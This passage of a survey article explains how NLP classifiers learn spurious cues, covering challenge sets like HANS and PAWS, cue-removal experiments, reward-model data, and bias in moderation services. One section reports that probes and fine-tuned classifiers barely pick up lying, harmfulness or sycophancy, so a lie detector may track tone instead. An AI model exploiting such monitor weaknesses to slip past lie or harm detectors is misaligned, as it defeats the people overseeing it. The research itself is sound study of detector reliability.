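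BERT's best run chose the correct one of two warrants 77 percent of the time, only three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because the task requires knowledge about the world that the examples do not supply. The word "not" occurred in exactly one of the two warrants in 64 percent of the examples, and choosing that warrant was right in 61 percent of those cases. In the test set alone it was right only 52 percent of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

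BERT scored up to 71 percent when given only the warrants. Adding the reasons raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71 percent and conclude that cues account for the whole 77 percent. Their argument is not very convincing, because it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition. The median score fell when reasons or claims were added to the warrants.

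Their second, much better test adds a copy of each argument with the opposite claim. In the Google example, the new claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, which makes the other warrant correct. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50 percent. When BERT was trained on the original arguments, its median score dropped from 71.2 percent to 50.5 on this test, and its best run dropped from 77.0 to 53.3. The symmetric test set of Schuster and colleagues for fact checking uses the same idea.

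Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of BERT after training on this dataset, which has only 1,210 training examples, but their result is weak evidence of what BERT could learn from more or better data.

### Bigger models and better training data

HANS, PAWS and the mirrored arguments all date from 2019. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, to see whether newer models still had the same problems (*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*). For each challenge set, they report the best score among models that were at least 85 percent accurate in-distribution. The table shows some of their results. The "hard" sets contain the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

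| Challenge set | What it tests | Best accuracy (%) | Compared with the same model in-distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | Shared words | 98.9 | +6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | Shared clauses | 71.2 | −21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | Shared stretches of words | 70.3 | −21.9 |
| Breaking NLI | Single words replaced by synonyms or antonyms | 97.9 | +6.7 |
| MNLI-hard | Cues in the hypothesis | 88.4 | −3.0 |
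| SNLI-hard | Cues in the hypothesis | 85.5 | −6.6 |
| PAWS-QQP | Scrambled words | 50.9 | −42.2 |

Models have made real progress on several of these test sets. In 2018, the best score on the hard part of SNLI was 72.7 percent. On HANS, BERT's averages over entailed and non-entailed pairs were about 56 percent for lexical overlap, 52 percent for subsequence and 57 percent for constituent. Scores for subsequence and constituent have improved much less than those for lexical overlap. A model that gets every entailed subsequence pair right needs to get only 41 percent of the non-entailed ones right to average 70.3 percent. On PAWS, the best model scored lower than the roughly 69 percent it would have got by labeling every pair a non-paraphrase.

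The lexical overlap figure may be unreliable, because Gupta and colleagues also report 98.9 percent for HANS as a whole. If its three parts are the same size, as they are in the original, the overall score can't exceed 80.1 percent, the average of the best scores on the parts. The models in the table also differed in architecture and pre-training, so the results don't isolate the effect of model size.

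Better training data may help more than size. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, one of their largest models, on WANLI, an NLI dataset they consider higher in quality than SNLI and MNLI. The model's accuracy did not drop notably on any part of HANS or on SNLI-hard. This is promising, but it is only one model, and its in-distribution accuracy was 78.3 percent, below their own threshold of 85, which left less room for a drop.

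### Prompted language models

A large language model that answers from a prompt has not been fine-tuned on MNLI, so it need not have learned MNLI's cues. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave eight such models 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS and 3,000 ordinary pairs from MNLI. These are some of the zero-shot results:

| Model | MNLI (%) | Non-entailed, lexical overlap (%) | Non-entailed, subsequence (%) | Non-entailed, constituent (%) |
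|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 did about as well as BERT on MNLI and far better on HANS, but it still missed about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The zero-shot scores hardly support this, since Llama 2 scored 46.4 percent at 7B, 6.0 percent at 13B and 53.8 percent at 70B on the non-entailed subsequence pairs.

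Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Adding three MNLI examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence pairs from 58.3 to 23.3 percent, and Llama 2 70B's from 53.8 to 3.1 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 6.0 to 56.8 percent but lowered GPT-4's from 73.5 to 61.3 percent.

Results on these test sets need to be checked against the ordinary test score. With examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B got 100 percent on every group of entailed pairs and 0 percent on every group of non-entailed pairs, as a model following the overlap rules would. But it scored only 35.6 percent on MNLI, where always answering "entailment" would score about 33 percent, so it was probably giving the same answer to almost everything, regardless of overlap.

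GPT-4 is several generations old, and comparable scores for newer models are scarce. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), no paper introducing a large language model since GPT-3 had reported results on an NLI benchmark. More recent studies point to related weaknesses on other tasks. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) examines whether models can generalise from common phrases to creative new uses. It reports two scores each for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (0.90 and 0.46) and for people (0.90 and 0.83). o1's lower score suggests a failure to generalise, which need not involve a spurious cue. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, by Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models often contradicted their own numerical knowledge, and the researchers identified three simple heuristics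 that influenced the answers.

### Unsuspected cues and unfamiliar sentences

A challenge set can only reveal reliance on cues that its designers thought of. A model could get 100 percent on HANS and still treat "never" as a sign of contradiction. The mirrored arguments are less limited because they neutralise every cue in the warrants, including those nobody has noticed, but they do not remove cues that depend on the claim and the warrant together. When Niven and Kao also trained models on mirrored arguments, the models did better than chance, which the researchers attribute to such cues.

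A low score on HANS doesn't necessarily mean that a model is using the overlap rules, though *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) takes it to mean that the model probably is. Some HANS sentences are strange, and a model may fail on them because it has rarely seen anything like them. For example, "The senators paid in the office danced" is hard to read even for people.

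The passive sentences in HANS provide some evidence against this explanation. BERT correctly recognized entailment in every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but it was wrong on every pair like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the first sentence does not entail the second. The premises have the same form, so an unfamiliar premise alone cannot explain the difference. BERT seems to have ignored who did what to whom, though it may have relied on word overlap because it had not learned to handle passives in this task.

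Schlegel and colleagues explain that a challenge set without training data tests what a model has learned from its existing data, while one with training data tests whether its architecture can learn the skill at all. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained BERT, it scored 100 percent on all six groups of HANS pairs. This does not show why BERT had failed before, because the new examples both contradicted the overlap rules and made the sentence types familiar.

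BERT could also have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some of them left out. On pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", accuracy rose from 8 to 84 percent even though BERT had not trained on that template. But when they left out the entailed passives and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100 percent to 0. It had probably learned another spurious cue, that a passive premise means "not entailment".

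## Experiments that plant or remove a cue

A low score on a challenge set does not prove that a classifier relies on a cue, and neither does a pattern in its ordinary predictions. A classifier that predicts "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contains "never" may be relying on that word, or it may be correctly detecting that many of those hypotheses contradict their premises.

Experiments can separate these explanations because the experimenter decides where the cue appears. Researchers can plant a cue in the training data so that it correlates with the label, then test the classifier on texts where it doesn't. They can also remove a cue from a trained classifier's input without changing the correct label, and compare the predictions before and after. If the edit changed nothing else that affects the prediction, any shift is due to the cue.

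### Two features that always occur together

Suppose every training text labelled X is code with Spanish wording and every text labelled Y is English prose. A classifier could fit this data equally well by separating code from prose or Spanish from English. The two rules give different labels only for Spanish prose and English code, so testing the classifier on those texts shows which rule it learned. A 2026 study of "feature strength", published as a forum post, ran this test on a language model fine-tuned on such data, and the model sorted the new texts by language.

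The researchers repeated the test with 37 features. Some were surface features, such as capital letters or the planted word "walnut". Others concerned style, such as hedging, or content, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable. Each pair could be combined in two ways, which gave 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Both classes in a contest covered the same topics.

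The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and compared fine-tuning with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The main probe was linear and used activations averaged over the whole passage.

To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers took the log-odds that the classifier would follow A instead of B, ln(p/(1 − p)), and averaged them over the two kinds of test text. They then looked for one number s per feature, its strength, such that

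D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B),

where D is the average log-odds. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result. If language had a strength of 12 and code a strength of 7 (invented figures), D would be 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of language.

To check the scores, the researchers fitted them to all pairs but one and predicted the remaining pair. R² was 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with probes, even though each feature had only one score. The rankings were similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

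For probes, a little algebra explains most of this. Let the average activations be m + a + b for Spanish code and m − a − b for English prose, where the vector a is the contribution of language and b that of code. A simple probe scores a passage by how far its activations lie along the direction a + b, which separates the two classes. For Spanish prose the activations are m + a − b, so the score relative to the midpoint m is

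(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore relies on the feature that shifts the activations more, and the margin is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature. This is an approximation, because real features do not simply add up. The researchers had no comparable explanation for fine-tuning. Planted strings, for example, affected fine-tuned classifiers much more than the strings' effect on the activations would suggest.

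Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the lies in the training texts were told in an emotional tone. A test passage claimed, in a flat tone, that an emperor had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides. Although every sentence was false, the classifier put the passage in the "not emotional" class with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on lies that also differ from the truth in style may therefore detect the style instead. Fine-tuned classifiers gave all four weak features more weight with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, especially harmfulness, but most of these features remained weak.

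### Naming the intended feature

The labels in these contests were just X and Y, and nothing in the training data indicated which feature was the intended one, so a classifier that sorted the texts by language had not made a mistake. The researchers therefore also tried naming the intended feature in the prompt, for instance by asking the model to classify passages only by how many specific figures they contained.

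Naming a feature in the instruction moved fine-tuned classifiers towards that feature in the large majority of cases, although some of the strongest features had less influence when named. On the 27B model it worked well even for lying. Probes barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. The instruction evidently changed the model's answer without much changing its representation of the text.

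The researchers also added a third combination to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. In the example, this would mean adding English code with the label X, so that language alone no longer predicts the label. Across all pairs, the classifier then got the fourth combination right in 69 percent of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength was larger than about 12.7, mostly for features such as lying. Three combinations still leave some ambiguity, because "Spanish or code" fits them as well as "code" does.

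Which feature a classifier learns can depend on how the features are paired as well as on their strength. The fine-tuned classifier learned to use mood when confident, happy texts had one label and hedged, sad texts had the other, but it learned to use confidence when confident, sad texts had one label and hedged, happy texts had the other. When two features were about equally strong, around 40 percent of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every text the same label.

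An AI system ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80 percent chance of being correct. The biggest worry is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. The broad finding that conspicuous surface features outweigh lying as cues is more reliable than the estimated strength of any one feature, which also depends on how Claude Haiku wrote it.

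### Finding a cue and editing it out

In a real dataset, researchers have to find the cues before they can remove them. Wang and colleagues, who gave the Spielberg example, do this with attention scores. They multiply each word's score by the probability of the predicted label, make the result negative if the predicted label is negative, and average each word's results over the dataset. They also lower the scores of rare words, because these scores can be high by chance.

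Comparing a word's scores across kinds of review is not enough to identify it as a spurious cue, because "delicious" matters mainly in restaurant reviews but is real evidence there. Swapping in synonyms is meant to avoid flagging such words, since a classifier that uses the meaning of "delicious" should make the same prediction with a similar word. In a favourable review of a remote control, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" flipped the prediction to negative. These swaps are interventions, but they change only single words, so they cannot test a cue such as the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis.

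Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, can handle such cues because it describes each one as a rule that a program can check. It has four stages:

1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a rule such as "the sentences share more than half the words of the shorter one". For MNLI it suggested 625. Repairing faulty rules and removing duplicates left 172.
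2. **Test them against the labels.** A program applies the rules to 5,000 examples. It keeps a rule only if its association with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. It then ranks the remaining rules and selects ten.
3. **Remove the cue.** GPT-4o makes a small edit that should remove the cue but preserve the correct label. The program checks that the cue is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
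4. **Compare the predictions.** For each accepted edit, the method computes Δp, the classifier's probability for the associated label after the edit minus its probability before. A cue counts as verified if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Before the third stage, a screening step checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's associated label too often when the cue is present but another label is correct. All ten MNLI cues passed this step. The final test then verified nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the result was the same in three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten cues.

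| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Verified | Verified |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Verified | Verified |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Verified | Verified |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Verified | Verified |
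| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Verified | Not verified |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not verified | Not verified |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as an example of a cue that strongly predicts the label but that neither classifier uses. The evidence for this is weak because the test used only 27 edited examples and, by their own calculation, had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop was also almost as large as the one for negation words. RoBERTa's results on the three cues that only BERT used are better evidence, since each cue was tested on 47 to 78 examples and RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than 3 points on average.

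In sentiment classification, the method tested 5 cues in the film-review dataset SST-2 and 8 in IMDB, and verified none of them. In one training run, removing the cues lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by an average of only 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDB. But the cues were all words such as "superb" and "awful", which are real evidence of sentiment. If an edit replaces "superb" with other words of praise, the prediction should stay the same. The result therefore suggests only that BERT doesn't depend on particular words of praise or blame.

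### Toxic comments and preferred answers

For toxicity detection, Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Six of the ten selected cues contained words for religious, ethnic or sexual identities. Together they covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female". The method found these cues without using the annotations. The other cues included frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

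All ten cues passed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa, and the effects were much larger than in NLI. In one BERT run, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the probability of "toxic" by 49 percentage points, and removing insults lowered it by 67. However, when a comment contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so these figures are upper limits for any single cue. In a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, interjections no longer passed for BERT. Insults are doubtful as a spurious cue, since calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic.

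They also applied the first two stages to RewardBench 2, which tests reward models, the models that developers use to score answers during training. Each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the safety part, apologetic refusals were associated with the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. In another part, length and formatting were associated with the rejected answers. A third part was built in a way that should have made length irrelevant, but length still had an odds ratio of 2.0. They didn't test any reward models, so these results are only correlations. Some may not be spurious, because refusing a dangerous request can be what makes an answer better.

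### Retraining against verified cues

A rule that detects a cue can also be used to balance the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped the training examples by label and by whether each cue was present, took the same number from each group, and retrained only the classifier's last layer on these examples. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this technique, known as deep feature reweighting, to measure how much information about the real task remains in a classifier that relies on a cue.

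The relevant score on CivilComments is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities). Retraining raised it from 59.0 to 71.8 percent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 percent for RoBERTa, though BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 percent. An earlier study that formed the groups using identity labels from human annotators had reached 70.1 percent, so the automatic rules were a good substitute for those labels here. The gain also implies that the classifiers' inner layers already contained information that the original last layer had not used well.

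The same technique did not help with NLI. It lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Training the classifier together with a small model that sees only the cues worked better. This method combines both models' predictions during training, so the classifier gains little from learning what the small model has already learned. A version that also reweighted the training examples raised BERT's score on HANS, the word-overlap challenge set, from 52.4 to 65.0 percent, and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent on HANS, so most of BERT's problem remained.

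It is less clear how much the elaborate search for cues contributed. With last-layer retraining on CivilComments, BERT reached 71.9 percent with the full method and 68.2 percent when the cues were just a statistically filtered list of words. With the two-model technique, a simple word list did better than the full method, at 69.3 percent against 66.0.

### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

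A cue can be a sentence structure as well as a word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn to connect a subject area with a sentence structure, which they define as a sequence of parts of speech. They took facts, such as a city's country or a work's genre, from a database based on Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own structure. The sentences used neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the missing item. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 such examples.

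They then varied the prompts in five ways and compared the structure the model had seen with that type of fact to structures from other types. These are the results for the largest instruction-tuned model, which has 13 billion parameters. The questions about Paris illustrate the variations and are not from the training data.

| Prompt | Illustration | Usual structure (%) | Another type's structure (%) |
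|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference to the score, but using a different structure cut it by more than half. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters gave similar results, so increasing the size did not solve the problem. Accuracy also fell sharply when random words filled the usual structure, so structure alone was not enough.

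Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a spurious correlation. In their data, structure strongly influences the answers, but calling the correlation spurious is questionable. The wording was deliberately neutral, so structure was often the only clue to which fact the model should give, and a model that used it was using the best evidence in the sentence.

They also tested models as released, on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data built from fixed templates. On Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, rewording the templates with synonyms gave these results:

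- OLMo-2-7B scored 85 percent with templates that counted as familiar and 48 percent with the others.
- GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent.
- Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 percent with both.

Llama-4's scores also hardly changed on an NLI dataset, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2, as OLMo-2-7B had.

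The way templates were classed as familiar or unfamiliar is a further problem, even for OLMo. A template counted as familiar for a given input if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. The model had therefore already failed on the "unfamiliar" templates, and it would probably do worse on reworded versions of them whether or not it had learned anything about structure and subject. The fine-tuning experiment is much stronger evidence because the researchers chose which structures the model would see with which facts.

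### Cues in fine-tuning data and in prompts

In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) compared the effects of cues in training data and in prompts, using cues that already existed in MNLI, the paraphrase dataset QQP and the reading dataset SQuAD. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these datasets and prompted models from the LLaMA and Alpaca families with a few examples from them. They then tested all the models on ordinary examples and on challenge sets, including HANS and PAWS.

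The prompted models were weaker overall, but their performance dropped much less on the challenge sets. Some of the remaining gap could have arisen because those sets were harder, so Weber and colleagues ran a second comparison that kept the test fixed and changed only the examples the models learned from. RoBERTa did much worse on the challenge sets when trained on the ordinary datasets than when trained on challenge examples. The kind of example in the prompt made little difference to the prompted models' performance.

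Examples in prompts can still lower accuracy. In the HANS experiments of Yuan and colleagues, adding MNLI examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 sharply less accurate on some of the pairs. They compared this prompt with one that had no examples, so the drop may have come from the presence of examples rather than from any cue in them. Weber and colleagues found that the phrasing of the instruction affected accuracy far more than the choice of examples did.

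The feature-strength study is consistent with this. When the researchers put examples with two perfectly correlated features in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, Qwen3-1.7B tended to prefer the same features as after fine-tuning, but by margins about six times smaller. A model has less opportunity to learn a cue from a handful of examples than from thousands of weight updates. Both results come from models that are small or old by current standards, and the 1.7B model could barely classify from examples.

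### Clean cues and imperfect edits

Planted cues usually predict the label more reliably, and appear in more texts, than natural ones. In the feature-strength contests, both features predicted the label perfectly and were available in every training text. In MNLI, negation words occur in about 32 percent of contradictions, and the pattern with the highest odds ratio occurs in only 1 percent. A classifier that learns a perfect cue may ignore one that is rare or often wrong. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varied the strength of the cue by planting correlations of 10 and 90 percent in tasks such as mathematics and question answering. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse. Planting a cue is therefore a good way to find out what a model can learn, but it gives a poor estimate of how often real classifiers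 go wrong.

Removing a natural cue avoids this problem, but the edit may change something else, as the clumsy swap of "loaf" for "bread" did. When a language model writes the edits, it can also change the meaning. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that Ravuru and Srivastava's method had accepted and found that the correct label was unchanged in 49 of 50 toxicity examples and 45 of 50 NLI examples. The five NLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

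Even a few such changes could matter, because a good classifier *should* lower its probability for "contradiction" if the edited sentence no longer contradicts the premise. If the label changed in 10 percent of the edits, and the classifier lowered its probability by 80 points in each of them, the average would fall by 8 points, which is about the size of the drop for negation words. RoBERTa's results are evidence against this explanation for the three cues that only BERT used, since both classifiers received the same edits and RoBERTa should have reacted to a changed label too. Changed labels could still explain the results for the other cues, because the reviewer checked only five edits for each.

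## Classifiers in use on real text

Websites use classifiers to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator, and AI developers use them to score the answers that language models write. Outside researchers usually can't see these systems' training data or plant cues in it, so they mostly have to compare a classifier's errors on different kinds of text.

A moderation classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags as abusive, and its false negative rate is the share of abusive texts that it misses. If the false positive rate is much higher for comments that contain the word "gay", the classifier may be using the word as a spurious cue.

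### Identity words as signs of abuse

Early versions of a toxicity classifier from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" occurred in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so probably more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. "Homosexual" was similarly skewed (0.8 against 0.2 percent), but "black" was hardly skewed at all (0.7 against 0.6 percent).

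To measure the effect, they put many identity words into the same templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every word appeared in the same sentences, any differences in error rates between words had to come from the words themselves.

They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all of them harmless. They chose passages containing the affected words, so that text containing each word was toxic about as often as text in the dataset as a whole. They balanced each word separately within each range of lengths because toxic comments tended to be short. They trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages instead.

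Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps between each identity word's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell by 29 percent with the balanced passages and rose by 5 percent with the random ones. The imbalance was therefore one cause of the problem, though most of the variation between words remained. The usual test on ordinary comments would not have detected the problem or the improvement, since the chance that the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was 96.0 percent before balancing and 95.9 percent after.

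The templates are much simpler than real comments, which usually give a classifier more information to use. But when Ravuru and Srivastava removed identity words from real comments in CivilComments, the predicted probability of "toxic" also fell.

### Dialect and biased labels

Dialect can act as a cue even if a text mentions no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. They then compared the classifiers' errors on tweets in African American English (AAE) and in English typical of white users.

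| Dataset | Error | AAE (%) | White-aligned English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | "Offensive", though annotators chose another label | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| 25,000 tweets | "None", though annotators chose another label | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 tweets | "Abusive", though annotators chose another label | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 tweets | "None", though annotators chose another label | 4.2 | 30.5 |

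In the smaller dataset, overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3 against 87.5 percent), which is possible only if annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. The classifier got 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets not labelled offensive wrong, but only 5.7 percent of all AAE tweets, so those not labelled offensive can have been at most about 12 percent of the AAE tweets.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7 percent for "offensive", against 18.5 percent for tweets in white-aligned English. Among users who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0 percent for tweets by African American users and 13.5 percent for tweets by white users. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the difference counts as an error only if the average tweet is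 equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues state as an assumption.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reported that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave African American English text toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as standard American English text. A difference in average scores is weaker evidence of bias than a difference in error rates, because the two sets of texts may differ in more than dialect.

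The labels themselves may be biased. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5 percent of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the tweet. This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of the drop may come from a wish not to seem prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

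If annotators mislabel harmless AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier that uses the full content of each tweet to reproduce their judgements will flag those tweets too. A correlation between dialect and flagging therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses dialect as a cue. The false positive rates in the table are better evidence, because they count only tweets that the classifier flagged and the annotators did not. The classifier flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive. But those tweets may have been closer to the borderline than the white-aligned ones, so the comparison doesn't prove that the classifier relies on dialect.

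### Audits of moderation services

Many websites buy moderation as a service. They send a comment to a provider and get back scores for categories such as hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services in 2024 with about five million queries. The table shows their error rates on the datasets Civil Comments, which has mostly longer comments, and HateXplain, which has short posts.

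| Service | Civil Comments, false positives (%) | Civil Comments, false negatives (%) | HateXplain, false positives (%) | HateXplain, false negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 | 8.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 | 28.1 | 61.2 | 10.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 | 25.6 | 41.1 | 8.9 |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3 | 20.9 | 42.3 | 20.6 |

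Results for some groups were much worse than these averages. Google's service labeled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, as toxic. Only 200 were toxic, so the service must have mislabeled at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues masked different combinations of words in the misclassified texts to measure how each word changed the score. In harmless texts that the services flagged, words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were often among the largest contributors. For Google's service on ToxiGen, 26 of the 50 largest contributors were identity words. The researchers examined only errors, so the analysis does not show how much the same words affected correct decisions.

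A service's errors on texts about a group don't always come from the identity word. Google's service had very high false positive rates for texts about Muslims, but its scores showed no large bias against Muslims when the researchers swapped the identity words in otherwise identical sentences. They suggest that other words common in texts about Muslims, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors.

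The error rates also depend on who labelled the data. Perspective's false positive rate was 3.3 percent on one dataset and 42.3 percent on the other, but the datasets differ in their definitions of hate speech as well as in their texts. When two of the researchers reread a sample of 928 supposed false positives, they judged 2 to 13 percent of them hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9 to 17 percent. In HateXplain, annotators had labelled 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral identity words as hateful, which leaves few harmless ones for measuring false positives, and those few may be unusual.

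Moderation is now moving from specialised classifiers to prompted language models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models, from DeepSeek, GLM, Hy4 and MiniMax, on HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 short test cases. Averaged over hateful and harmless cases, their accuracy was between 95.3 and 96.6 percent. The models produced more false positives for some groups than for others, mostly because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group have adopted for their own use) for only some groups. Most of the difference disappeared when the wording was the same for every group.

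This is good news about identity words, but HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have trained on it. Hy4 and DeepSeek also missed hateful statements about women more often than identically worded statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for classifiers. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 social media posts, each judged by at least five members of the relevant community. None reliably agreed with the community members' judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

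Some of that disagreement may come from how the researchers interpreted the systems' outputs. LlamaGuard 3, for example, only labels a text as safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of harm it contains. The researchers counted every "unsafe" label as meaning that the slur was derogatory, though a writer can use a slur with pride in a post that also contains a threat.

### Article length in fake-news detection

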